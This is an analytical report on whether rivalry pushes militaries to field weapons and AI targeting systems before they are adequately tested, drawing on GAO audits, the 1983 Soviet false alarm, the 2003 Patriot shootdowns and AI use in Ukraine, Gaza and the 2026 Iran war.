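Hegseth made his general case for speed in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that programmes should accept a greater chance of technical failure so that troops don't have to fight with outdated weapons. The delays he complains about are real. GAO found in 2025 that major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from 10 years in 2019. GAO shares his worry that adversaries are innovating faster.

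But GAO disagrees that testing causes most of the delay. Programme managers often blame delays on problems that testers found, and GAO compares testing to a "canary in the coal mine". In its account, managers promise too much at the start, and tests later show that the plan was unrealistic. If the Pentagon removed the tests, troops would discover the faults instead.

GAO wants the Pentagon to involve testers from the beginning, test in repeated short cycles and keep asking users for feedback. Hegseth wants something partly similar for AI, with operators trying new tools and giving feedback within days. The two approaches differ mainly in how much authority testers would have. The Pentagon accepted seven of the 13 recommendations GAO made on testing policy in December 2025, partly accepted five and rejected one. By March 2026, the Pentagon was planning to revise some of the policies, but GAO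 still listed the first recommendation as open.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the Pentagon's faster middle-tier process between 2018 and 2025 had immature technology when they started. Nine that started with several immature technologies made only limited progress on them. Some programmes reached the end of the process without a weapon that troops could use. GAO recommended that programmes start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

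These programmes were hasty, but the haste did not always lead to early fielding. A weapon that never works well enough to field wastes money but endangers no one in a crisis. The danger Danzig and Horowitz describe comes from a weapon that works well enough for a military to adopt and then fails in a way nobody expected.

### Dark Eagle

Dark Eagle, the US Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon, is closer to that description. It launches a non-nuclear warhead on a glider that travels at more than five times the speed of sound. American officials often justified such weapons by pointing to foreign ones. China paraded a hypersonic missile, the DF-17, in October 2019, and Russia declared its Avangard glider operational two months later.

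The Army planned to equip its first battery by 2023. It delivered the launchers and other ground equipment in 2021, before a complete missile had flown. The first flight test of a complete missile failed in June 2022, and the Pentagon called off launches in March and September 2023 after problems appeared in the final checks. The Army missed its deadline, but complete missiles flew successfully in June and December 2024. The December launch was the first to use the Army's own launcher and command post.

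In its annual report published in early 2025, the test office confirmed that the Dark Eagle missile had flown. But it did not have enough data to judge whether the weapon would be effective in combat, how much damage it would do, whether soldiers could keep it working, or whether it would survive an enemy attack. The Army still planned to complete its first battery that year.

Two successful flights are weak evidence that a missile is reliable. A missile that works only half the time has a one in four chance of succeeding twice in a row. To show with 95% confidence that a missile works at least 90% of the time, testers would need about 29 successes without a failure. No programme is likely to fire that many expensive missiles before fielding, so testers also rely on simulations and on trials of separate parts. Those methods are weakest for a new kind of weapon, because there are few real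 flights to check the simulations against.

Dark Eagle is a fairly good example of a military planning to field a weapon before its independent testers could assess it, partly because of foreign competition. But the failed and cancelled test launches did delay the programme, and a lack of data doesn't show that the missile is unsafe. If it has a serious fault, the most likely result is a missed target. The worse possibility is that a president relies on the missile in a crisis because officials have described it as ready.

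### Replicator

The Replicator programme has the clearest link to a rival. In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She said the purpose was to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and soldiers. The programme favoured drones that commanders would be willing to lose.

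The deadline passed in August 2025. Press reports put the number delivered in the hundreds and described some systems as unreliable, too expensive or too slow to manufacture. The programme also struggled with software to control large numbers of drones from different companies. Later that year, the Pentagon moved the work to a new group within its special operations command.

So the best-documented result of the hurry is that Replicator missed its target. Concern about China led the Pentagon to set an ambitious schedule, but the public record does not establish that the schedule put unsafe drones into service. Missing the target would count as restraint if the Pentagon held back drones because they were unreliable, but not if factories couldn't build them in time.

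Most of the missing evidence is about testing. The Pentagon kept many of the chosen systems and their numbers secret, and it has not published records showing which trials each drone passed, failed or skipped. Without those records, researchers cannot tell whether the few hundred drones that arrived were ready. They could have been fielded too early even though the programme was late.

### How little is public about China and Russia

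Neither China nor Russia publishes anything comparable to GAO's audits or the American test office's annual reports. In its October 2026 review, GAO says only that adversaries and competitors are investing heavily in AI. That investment could go into careful testing as easily as into hasty deployment. Some writers in Chinese military journals have raised concerns about unreliable AI and inadequate testing, so some Chinese specialists know about the problem, but their articles don't show what China's armed forces do about it.

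Outsiders sometimes learn of a weapon's failure from satellite photographs. In September 2023, the head of Russia's space agency said that Sarmat, a new intercontinental nuclear missile, had gone on combat duty. A year later, satellite photographs showed a large crater at its test silo, apparently from a failed launch. Outside analysts could not tell from the photographs whether Russia had put the missile into service before finishing its tests or had announced its deployment prematurely.

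This lack of evidence makes it almost impossible to compare countries. The United States appears in nearly every documented case here because it publishes its problems, not necessarily because it has more of them. Danzig expects that countries copying a new weapon will often have lower safety standards, but this remains largely untested for China and Russia. American officials may have secret intelligence on the question, but Hegseth cites none in his unclassified memorandum asking the military to take more risk.

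## Failures of earlier automated defences: 1983 and 2003

Auditors can determine whether a weapon entered service with too little testing, but not whether its faults later led anyone to misjudge a threat. The evidence of such misjudgments is better for the Soviet satellites that falsely reported an American missile attack in September 1983, and for the American Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

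### A warning system with known faults

In the early 1980s, Soviet radars could detect American warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which left the leadership perhaps 15 minutes to decide what to do. The Soviet Union wanted satellites to extend this to about 30 minutes, because a satellite can see a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*).

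*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) traces the Oko ("eye") satellites to a 1972 plan. Each followed a long, narrow orbit and could watch the American missile fields for about six hours a day. Continuous coverage therefore required at least four. The satellites viewed the fields almost edge-on, so a rising missile would appear against black space instead of the bright Earth.

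This view kept out sunlight reflected from clouds, which an infrared sensor can mistake for a missile's exhaust. Forden and colleagues believe that the engineers also limited the sensors to wavelengths that the atmosphere absorbs, which hid a missile for roughly the first minute of its flight but reduced false alarms. The engineers therefore knew about the failure mode that caused the 1983 alarm and had given up some performance to prevent it.

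The satellites had many other faults. The Soviet Union launched the first 13 between 1972 and 1979, and only seven of them worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that went off if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 destroyed themselves in this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983.

The military nevertheless accepted the system for limited service in 1978, a year in which it never had more than two working satellites in orbit. Podvig suspects that only the ground control centre began work that year. Until 1981 the satellites could not observe the American missile bases from their orbits, and they were probably monitoring test launches from California. The system went on full combat duty in 1982 with seven working satellites, but malfunctions and software problems continued.

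### Whether rivalry hurried it into service

Some writers state that the Soviet Union rushed the satellites into service, and Chatham House, a London research institute, repeats the phrase in its study of the 1983 alarm. The claim seems to rest on the word of Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty that night. In Forden and colleagues' article, it appears in a passage about Petrov, who believed that investigators had tried to blame him instead of admitting that the equipment was flawed.

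Podvig describes considerable delays in the system's entry into service, and ten years passed between the plan and combat duty. He does not report that fear of the United States hastened the process. The decision to accept the system in 1978 with so few satellites looks premature, but he gives no reason for it, and it could have had as much to do with a deadline as with fear of the United States.

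Rivalry helps explain why the programme began. *Early warning satellites in Russia* (2005) describes it as an effort "to make up for lost time" against the United States, which already had warning satellites. But the tension of 1983 is a poor explanation for haste. One of the main new threats that year was the Pershing II missile, which the United States was about to deploy in Europe. The Oko satellites could not have detected its launch from there, because they could detect only launches from American territory.

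### The night of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight, the computer at the satellite control centre south of Moscow reported a missile launch from the United States. It then reported four more and gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

In Forden and colleagues' reconstruction, sunlight reflected off clouds probably caused the false alarm. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 km up, and in line with the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. High clouds probably lay over the base, above much of the air that would normally absorb reflected sunlight. Clouds usually scatter light in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the angle allowed them to act like mirrors. As different clouds reflected the sunlight, the computer counted further launches. The edge-on view, which normally kept sunlight out, had put the satellite in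 the path of the reflection. Podvig adds that the software could not handle such reflections properly.

Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. According to Chatham House, readings from other satellites matched the first, but he had no confirmation from radar or telescopes. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles from a single base. He had also been debugging the main computer for several weeks, and the very high reliability rating made him suspicious because the system should not have been able to give it in those conditions. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds that the attack was real at "50/50".

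PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) points out that Petrov's accounts varied over the years. In some interviews he said he was not allowed to use what the operators at the monitors told him, and in others that their failure to see any missiles helped him decide. The article also quotes a retired Russian general, Vasily Lata, who says that the satellites were still in trial operation and had no part in decisions about retaliation. This conflicts with Podvig's account, which has the system on combat duty from 1982. If Lata is right, the Soviet military had been more cautious with the new system than most accounts suggest.

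Podvig doubts that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. In *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022), published on his website, he argues that the popular story wrongly assumes the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning. Soviet planners expected to absorb an attack and then retaliate, and their later system for automatic retaliation served the same aim. The computer automatically sent its alarm up the chain of command, and at least three centres above Petrov's would have assessed it. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised the error. At worst, the General Staff would have issued a preliminary command to prepare the forces for retaliation, and nobody would have launched missiles until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory.

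Podvig still thinks Petrov showed courage, because the designers were proud that computers, and not people, assessed the signals.

### How fear changes the meaning of an alarm

Soviet leaders had feared a surprise attack for some time. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began a large operation to look for signs of one, and the inflated reports it received increased their fear. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people aboard. The Soviet military had mistaken it for an American reconnaissance aircraft.

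Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real, and it shows why such fear matters. Suppose that a warning system detects 99% of real attacks, and that on a night without an attack it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm. If p is the chance of an attack that night, as leaders judged it before the alarm, then

P(attack, given an alarm) = 0.99p / [0.99p + 0.001(1 − p)]

If leaders think the chance of an attack that night is 1 in 100,000, they would expect 100 attacks in ten million such nights. The system would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so an alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real. If they think the chance is 1 in 100, they would expect 100,000 attacks in ten million nights. The system would detect 99,000 and raise 9,900 false alarms, so an alarm would have a 91% chance of being real. The results differ only because the leaders started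 with different beliefs about the chance of an attack, since the sensors and the signal are the same in both cases.

Leaders could also misjudge how often the system errs, especially if it is new. The table adds a system that raises false alarms ten times as often.

| Chance of attack that night, as judged before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is real, if 1 night in 1,000 brings a false alarm | If 1 night in 100 does |
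|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 50% |

Frightened leaders who trusted the designers' figure of 1 in 1,000 would be 91% sure of an attack when they should be only 50% sure. Fielding a system early can therefore cause misjudgement even if the system never does anything its engineers would call a malfunction. Calm leaders would make a much smaller mistake, because they would think the alarm was probably false whichever figure they used.

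A second sensor can undo much of the effect of fear. Suppose frightened leaders also have a radar with the same error rates as the satellites, and its errors are independent of theirs. If the radar detects nothing when missiles should be in view, the chance of a real attack falls from 91% to 9%. In 1983 this check required waiting, because missiles take time to rise into the radars' view. A state that plans to fire before the radars can confirm an attack gives up this check.

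Petrov reasoned similarly about the five missiles. He thought such a small attack very unlikely, so he took the number of launches as evidence of an error.

The figures are invented, and nobody knows how likely Soviet leaders thought an attack was. The calculation shows how fear could lead people to mistake a false alarm for a real attack, but establishing that it did would require archival evidence. The officer who assessed the 1983 alarm dismissed it.

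### What changed, and what more time could have fixed

The defence minister had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer, according to a semi-official Russian account. In 1984 the Soviet Union began to keep a satellite in geostationary orbit, where it stays above the same point on the equator. The new satellite had a different view of the American missile fields, so sunlight was much less likely to dazzle both kinds of satellite at once. Engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out reflected sunlight.

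Some of the system's weaknesses came from its immaturity, and more time would probably have fixed them. Satellites launched after 1985 lasted 40 months on average, twice as long as the working satellites launched earlier. Even the lack of a backup was partly due to immaturity. According to Podvig, the designers at first avoided geostationary orbit partly because launches to it were expensive and the early satellites did not last long enough to justify the cost. If the Soviet Union had waited for longer-lived satellites, it could have started with two viewing angles.

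The reflection itself would have been harder to find in trials. It required the sun, a satellite, a missile field and high clouds to line up, which could happen only near an equinox. The system had already been through several equinoxes with no publicly known alarm as serious. Another year of testing might have revealed the problem, but only with luck.

Older warning systems have also failed. On 9 November 1979, American missile crews prepared to launch after someone loaded a warning computer with a training tape that simulated a massive Soviet strike. Officials discovered the mistake by checking the raw data from their satellites, which showed no launches. In January 1995, Russian radars mistook a scientific rocket launched from Norway for an American Trident missile. Forden and colleagues think that Oko satellites, the kind that raised the false alarm in 1983, helped to reassure Russian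 leaders by showing that no missiles had left their bases in the United States.

The 1983 case is strongest as evidence of how an imperfect system can bring people close to misjudgement. It provides no evidence for the part of the causal claim about armed response, because the documented Soviet reaction was to improve the warning system, and the United States could hardly have responded to an incident that remained secret until the 1990s.

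### How Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft

Patriot is an American ground-based missile system for air defence. Its radar tracks objects, and its computer classifies them and displays each as an icon. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot also sends friendly aircraft a coded request to identify themselves, which their onboard equipment should answer.

Engineers designed the Patriot system in the 1970s to shoot down aircraft. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon spent $3 billion improving its ability to destroy ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). In the 2003 war, crews used Patriot for missile defence. They had no orders to defend against aircraft, but they could protect themselves from anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

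Late in the evening of 22 March 2003, Greenwich time, a British Tornado bomber was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported that the Patriot crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

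A British board of inquiry found no single cause. The statement to Parliament in Hansard (2004) names the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment and Patriot's broad criteria for classifying objects as anti-radiation missiles. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists the board's other findings, which include the rules of engagement, crew training, the routes planned for aircraft and the battery's "autonomous" operation. "Autonomous" here meant that the battery was working alone, not that it fired without people.

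*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that a US Central Command investigation found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures. Those procedures therefore allowed a crew to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

Later in the war, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

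### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and almost certainly hit every one. The board attributed the attacks on friendly aircraft to three weaknesses, though it cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes:

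- The identification equipment "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises.
- Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and ships did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- The system worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained crews to trust its software.

The third weakness resembles the automation bias that Horowitz and Kahn measured in members of the public, except that the Patriot crews' trust came from training. That training suited the war the designers had in mind, in which many missiles would arrive together and a crew that stopped to question each one would be too late. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged.

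The arithmetic is the same as for the nuclear alarm. The two losses amount to about one in every 20,000 flights, a very low error rate. But real targets were also scarce, and the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles for the two friendly aircraft they shot down. Sixty Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare mistake was likely to happen at least once.

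Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's test office, asked in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* why Patriot crews were firing at aircraft when the coalition controlled the sky. The crews would answer that the computer had labelled the aircraft as missiles. Coyle argued that a system that cannot tell the two apart needs much stricter rules on when to fire. The board similarly recommended giving operators more control and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also expected future wars to bring missiles and aircraft at the same time, when extra checks would have greater drawbacks.

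Patriot was an old system, so haste in deploying it explains little of this. Its identification failures had appeared repeatedly in exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed them. The Army had enough time to find the fault but did not fix it, so Patriot still fits the definition of premature deployment.

Because enemy missiles were fast, the defences operated automatically and crews had about a minute to decide. This fits Horowitz's argument that armed forces automate to avoid losing on speed. But the threat came from Iraqi missiles, and none of the investigations mentions the United States hurrying to match a rival's air defences.

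Some of the risk was unavoidable, because a crew that sees thousands of friendly aircraft, some with broken equipment, will occasionally face one that looks like a threat. But the classification criteria did not have to be so wide, and realistic trials among heavy friendly traffic could have shown how dangerous they were.

### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed the theory of normal accidents in the 1980s, traced such accidents to two properties of a system. Its parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow, and they are tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

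The high reliability school drew on studies of organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. Its members attribute these organisations' reliability to training, redundancy, attention to small errors and a willingness to let the person closest to a problem challenge the plan.

The Soviet alarm supports Perrow on the first property, since a viewing angle chosen to keep out sunlight helped to let it in. But the system was not tightly coupled, because Petrov could telephone his superiors, they could check with others, and Soviet plans did not call for firing until warheads had landed. Launch on warning removes most of this slack. Rivalry gives states a reason to shorten the time between an alarm and a response, so it could make accidents more dangerous even if Perrow is right that testing cannot prevent them.

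The Soviet response supports the other school. Engineers studied the error and added a second point of view. American officials had also caught their own mistake in 1979 by using an independent check. The Patriot case is harder for this school to explain, because the exercises had provided the kind of early warning an organisation is supposed to learn from, yet the fault was still there when the war began. Together, these cases suggest that armed forces can learn from such errors but cannot be relied on to do so.

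Two accidents cannot settle the dispute, because both schools expect serious accidents to be rare. To settle it, researchers would have to compare many similar systems over many years, including those that never failed.

Ding (2024) offers a third explanation in *Machine Failing*, which includes the Patriot shootdowns among its four cases. He accepts that operators made errors, but argues that how senior procurement officials and contractors chose to develop software was central to the risk of accidents. In his account, a better organisational culture in the Army would not have prevented a Patriot computer malfunction that arose because the soldiers who used the system were too far removed from the contractors who wrote its software.

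The Defense Science Board's findings partly support Ding, because the Board criticised Patriot's software and displays as a poor match for the war. But it also found problems with training and with identification equipment on aircraft, and missing links between units, which better Patriot software alone would not have fixed. If Ding is right, longer trials at the end of a programme will help less than involving testers and users from the beginning, as GAO proposed.

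## AI in the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

In 2003, Patriot crews had about a minute to accept or reject a computer's label for an aircraft. Armed forces now also use software to label buildings, vehicles and people, and to steer weapons towards them. The wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran have shown a good deal about how these newer systems go wrong, although most of the information comes from anonymous officials, manufacturers and the warring governments.

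### From sensor data to an approved strike

Many of the new systems are decision-support systems, which sort data and propose targets or actions for a person to approve. The main American one is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion contract. Errors can enter at every stage of Maven's process, which Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes as bringing satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals together on one screen, classifying possible targets, recommending weapons and assembling a strike plan.

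| Stage | What happens | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Satellites, drones and intercepts supply data | The image is old, or camouflage hides the object |
| Identification | Software or an analyst labels the object, and the label goes into a database | The label is wrong, or was once right and nobody updated it |
| Ranking | Software puts the targets in order and suggests a weapon for each | A harmless site with a wrong label gets a high rank |
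| Review | Analysts, lawyers and commanders approve or reject the target | Reviewers all consult the same wrong record, or have too little time |
| Strike | The weapon flies to a set of coordinates or to an object its camera is following | It hits something nearby |

Several reviews give much less protection if they all depend on one record. Suppose five reviewers each have an even chance of noticing a mistake. If they check independently, all five miss it about 3% of the time. If all five only read the same database entry, they miss any error in it every time.

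Software can also be worse than people at identification. Pentagon figures, published by Bloomberg in 2024 and repeated by Air Force Times, put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are at least two years old, and they don't show whether a newer version would detect that a military building had become a school.

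American commanders were already using Maven by then. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, notes that a US official first said publicly in February 2024 that machine learning had helped identify the targets of particular strikes. Those strikes hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

### Drones that steer themselves in Ukraine

A small attack drone normally sends video to a pilot, who steers it by radio. Jamming can break this link, often in the last few hundred metres, because defenders place jammers close to what they want to protect. Both Russia and Ukraine have therefore given some drones a small computer that can finish the flight. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and the software then follows that part of the image and steers the drone towards it. Smoke, trees or a similar vehicle can make the software lose the target or switch to another.

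A drone of this kind isn't fully an autonomous weapon, because a person still selects the target. But Ukraine's military intelligence service said in 2025 that the Russian V2U drone could search for and select targets itself. Ukraine has an interest in how people see Russian weapons, but it also published details of the drone's components, which other specialists can assess.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that automatic guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These figures don't come from a controlled trial, and units may give their best drones to their best crews. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones for the Ukrainian front, told Military Times that automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged.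 Both could be right if they are describing different tasks, since following a tank that a pilot has already marked is easier than finding one under a camouflage net.

There is little public information about failures of AI weapons. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence research institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. That figure includes failures caused by jamming, broken parts, bad weather and pilot error, and it mostly concerns drones that people steered all the way. There seems to be no public count of self-guided drones that hit the wrong vehicle or a civilian. Ukrainian manufacturers worry about such strikes, according to Air Force Times.

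Both armies also counter jamming without AI, by flying drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre carries the pilot's commands, and jammers can't affect it. It limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but a person stays in control until impact. Pressure from an enemy therefore doesn't always push armies towards more autonomy.

### Whether the front is a better test than a firing range

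Supporters of fast fielding argue that war exposes faults sooner than any peacetime trial. One example is the American Excalibur artillery shell, which steers by satellite navigation. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that about 70% of these shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming, only 6% did. Patt estimated that a new weapon in Ukraine stays at peak effectiveness for about two weeks. The United States had already tested Excalibur and used it in earlier wars, so the drop is explained by Danzig's point that a military cannot test its systems against its actual enemy beforehand.

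Combat also reveals faults sooner because armies fly far more drones in war than in trials. Suppose a guidance fault appears on one flight in 200. A peacetime trial of 50 flights has only a 22% chance of revealing it. An army that flies 5,000 such drones a week would see it about 25 times in the first week. If engineers hear from crews every few days, they could send out a correction before a peacetime programme had finished planning its second trial.

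This argument is convincing for cheap drones, because the army usually loses little more than the drone when one misses, and a second drone overhead may film the strike. But automatic guidance takes over when the pilot has lost the video, so without a second drone the army may never learn what was hit. Feedback is even scarcer for nuclear warning systems, and a single false alarm could be disastrous. A defence ministry that copied Ukraine's methods for such a system would take on the risk without most of the benefit.

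The war in Ukraine is strong evidence that a rival's actions can make an army field a weapon sooner. Each side changes its drones because the other has changed its jammers, and neither can wait for the trials that a peacetime defence ministry would expect. It is harder to judge whether they field these drones too early, since soldiers also die while a useful weapon is still being tested. Russia and Ukraine were also already at war, so their use of drones is not evidence of whether early fielding makes states at peace misjudge each other.

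The drone war has put pressure on other governments too. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the United States had been "caught flat-footed", according to Hindustan Times. He said the country made about 1,000 drones under the previous administration and now has a stockpile of about 500,000. Ukraine estimates it will build eight to ten million drones in 2026.

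### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

In Gaza, the main controversy is about software that proposes whom and what to attack. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and the Hebrew site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender, which gave residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or to Islamic Jihad. It looked for people who behaved like known members, for example in how often they changed phones. Officers chose the score above which a person became a target, so they could add targets by lowering that threshold. According to the investigation, the list of targets reached about 37,000 people early in the war.

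The officers said a manual check of several hundred names had found Lavender right about 90% of the time. The military then allowed them to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. They reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking a target's sex would catch a woman listed in error, but not a man who shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone, and the officers described such mistakes. The military did not attack everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not a count of people killed. The real number of errors could be higher, because lowering the required score would add people who resembled known members less closely.

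The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

The existence of the other system, the Gospel, is not in dispute. It recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and the military itself advertised in 2023 that the system produced targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that such a system had generated 100 targets a day during the 2021 conflict in Gaza, compared with the roughly 50 a year that analysts had produced there before.

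The error rate and the review times remain allegations. They are fairly credible, since the officers were describing their own conduct and gained little by admitting it, but a single journalist selected and interviewed them, and no outsider has examined the software. The officers and the military may also disagree partly about wording. If a program scores people and leaves the formal decision to an officer, the officers could say it "identifies" militants while the military says it only supports analysts.

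If the officers are right, Gaza shows that a person can remain formally in charge while doing almost no checking. But it is poor evidence that an arms race causes this, because Hamas had no comparable software for Israel to match, and the officers said the pressure came from superiors who wanted more targets.

### Maven in the war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes over 38 days, and say the opening tempo was more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

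Maven's role in this is less clear than some of the reporting suggests. Military Times writes that the system generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day, which helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets. Kane and Chaudhry write that it was used to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets. Both refer to the Washington Post's reporting. The figure of 1,000 may originally have been the number of targets American forces struck, not the number Maven generated.

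Accounts also differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude did inside Maven. Military Times reported that it ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. He reports that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites it already had on file.

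Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made the most modest claim, that developing targets relied less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite images and other human-led work. "We're not that sophisticated in doing these kinds of things," he said of AI-generated targets. The Pentagon was facing questions about civilian deaths, which gave him a reason to play down AI, and he declined to discuss the best-known case.

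His statement may still be compatible with heavy use of Maven, because developing a target (gathering evidence that a site is military) is separate from planning a strike (deciding which sites to hit first and with what). People may have done most of the target development over many years, with software then speeding up the planning. If so, AI mainly let commanders use an old list much faster, including any mistakes in it.

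### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war in Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Its building had once been inside the base, but satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separated them by 2016. The school also had its own website. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 deaths, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports at least 175. Later reports give more than 150, including at least 123 children.

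Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to hold the United States directly responsible for the strike, and that Washington denies responsibility. But American officials who have spoken anonymously about the Pentagon's own inquiry treat the strike as an American error.

That inquiry is unpublished, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from Bloomberg, which cited officials familiar with its findings. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises the findings as showing that American records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that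 the main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and that its replacement is years late.

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target, and confidence that it was military stayed high throughout. Diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before the operation, so the reviewers had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets.

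The Pentagon had also weakened a separate check, its work to reduce civilian harm. About 200 people once did this work, according to ProPublica. They helped draw up lists of places not to strike, such as schools, and checked that targets were military. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Hegseth had cut these teams by 90%. At Central Command, which ran the campaign, the team reportedly shrank from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the Minab site. One person checking 1,000 targets over three 12-hour days would have had about two minutes for each, compared with more than 20 minutes for a team of ten.

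None of the available reporting establishes that AI chose the school. Albergotti's sources, who are former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blame the people who compiled the target list. They think the base had probably been on the list for years, and that AI might have prevented the strike, since an internet search would have found the school. Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge, also thought the missile had simply gone to the coordinates it was given.

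Bloomberg's sources say that over-reliance on AI contributed. They seem to mean that some staff expected Maven to detect old or contradictory intelligence, which it did not do. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Bloomberg reports that Palantir has since developed functions for re-examining the intelligence behind a target.

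If staff did trust Maven to make this check, their mistake differs slightly from ordinary automation bias, in which people accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. Staff would have assumed that Maven had made a check it never made, while the contrary evidence was in a system they were not looking at. Trials in which the intended users worked to a deadline with some deliberately outdated records might have exposed this mistake.

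The unpublished inquiry leaves several questions open:

- Did Maven rank or recommend the school, or did it only display a target that people had already listed?
- Did anyone carry out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target? The Decoder reports that this is unclear.
- Did anyone ask for software to compare old and new satellite images of the site? Albergotti's sources did not know.
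- Would the site have been on the first day's list if planners had prepared fewer targets?

The Pentagon could answer some of these questions, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says officials planned to delay its report on the strike until after the elections, even though it had been almost complete for months.

Even on the worst account, Minab is weak evidence that an arms race led to early fielding. The best-documented fault was in an old database, Maven had been in use for years, and the time pressure came from the collapse of talks. Minab is better evidence of what happens when software lets commanders plan more strikes while the capacity to check them stays the same or shrinks.

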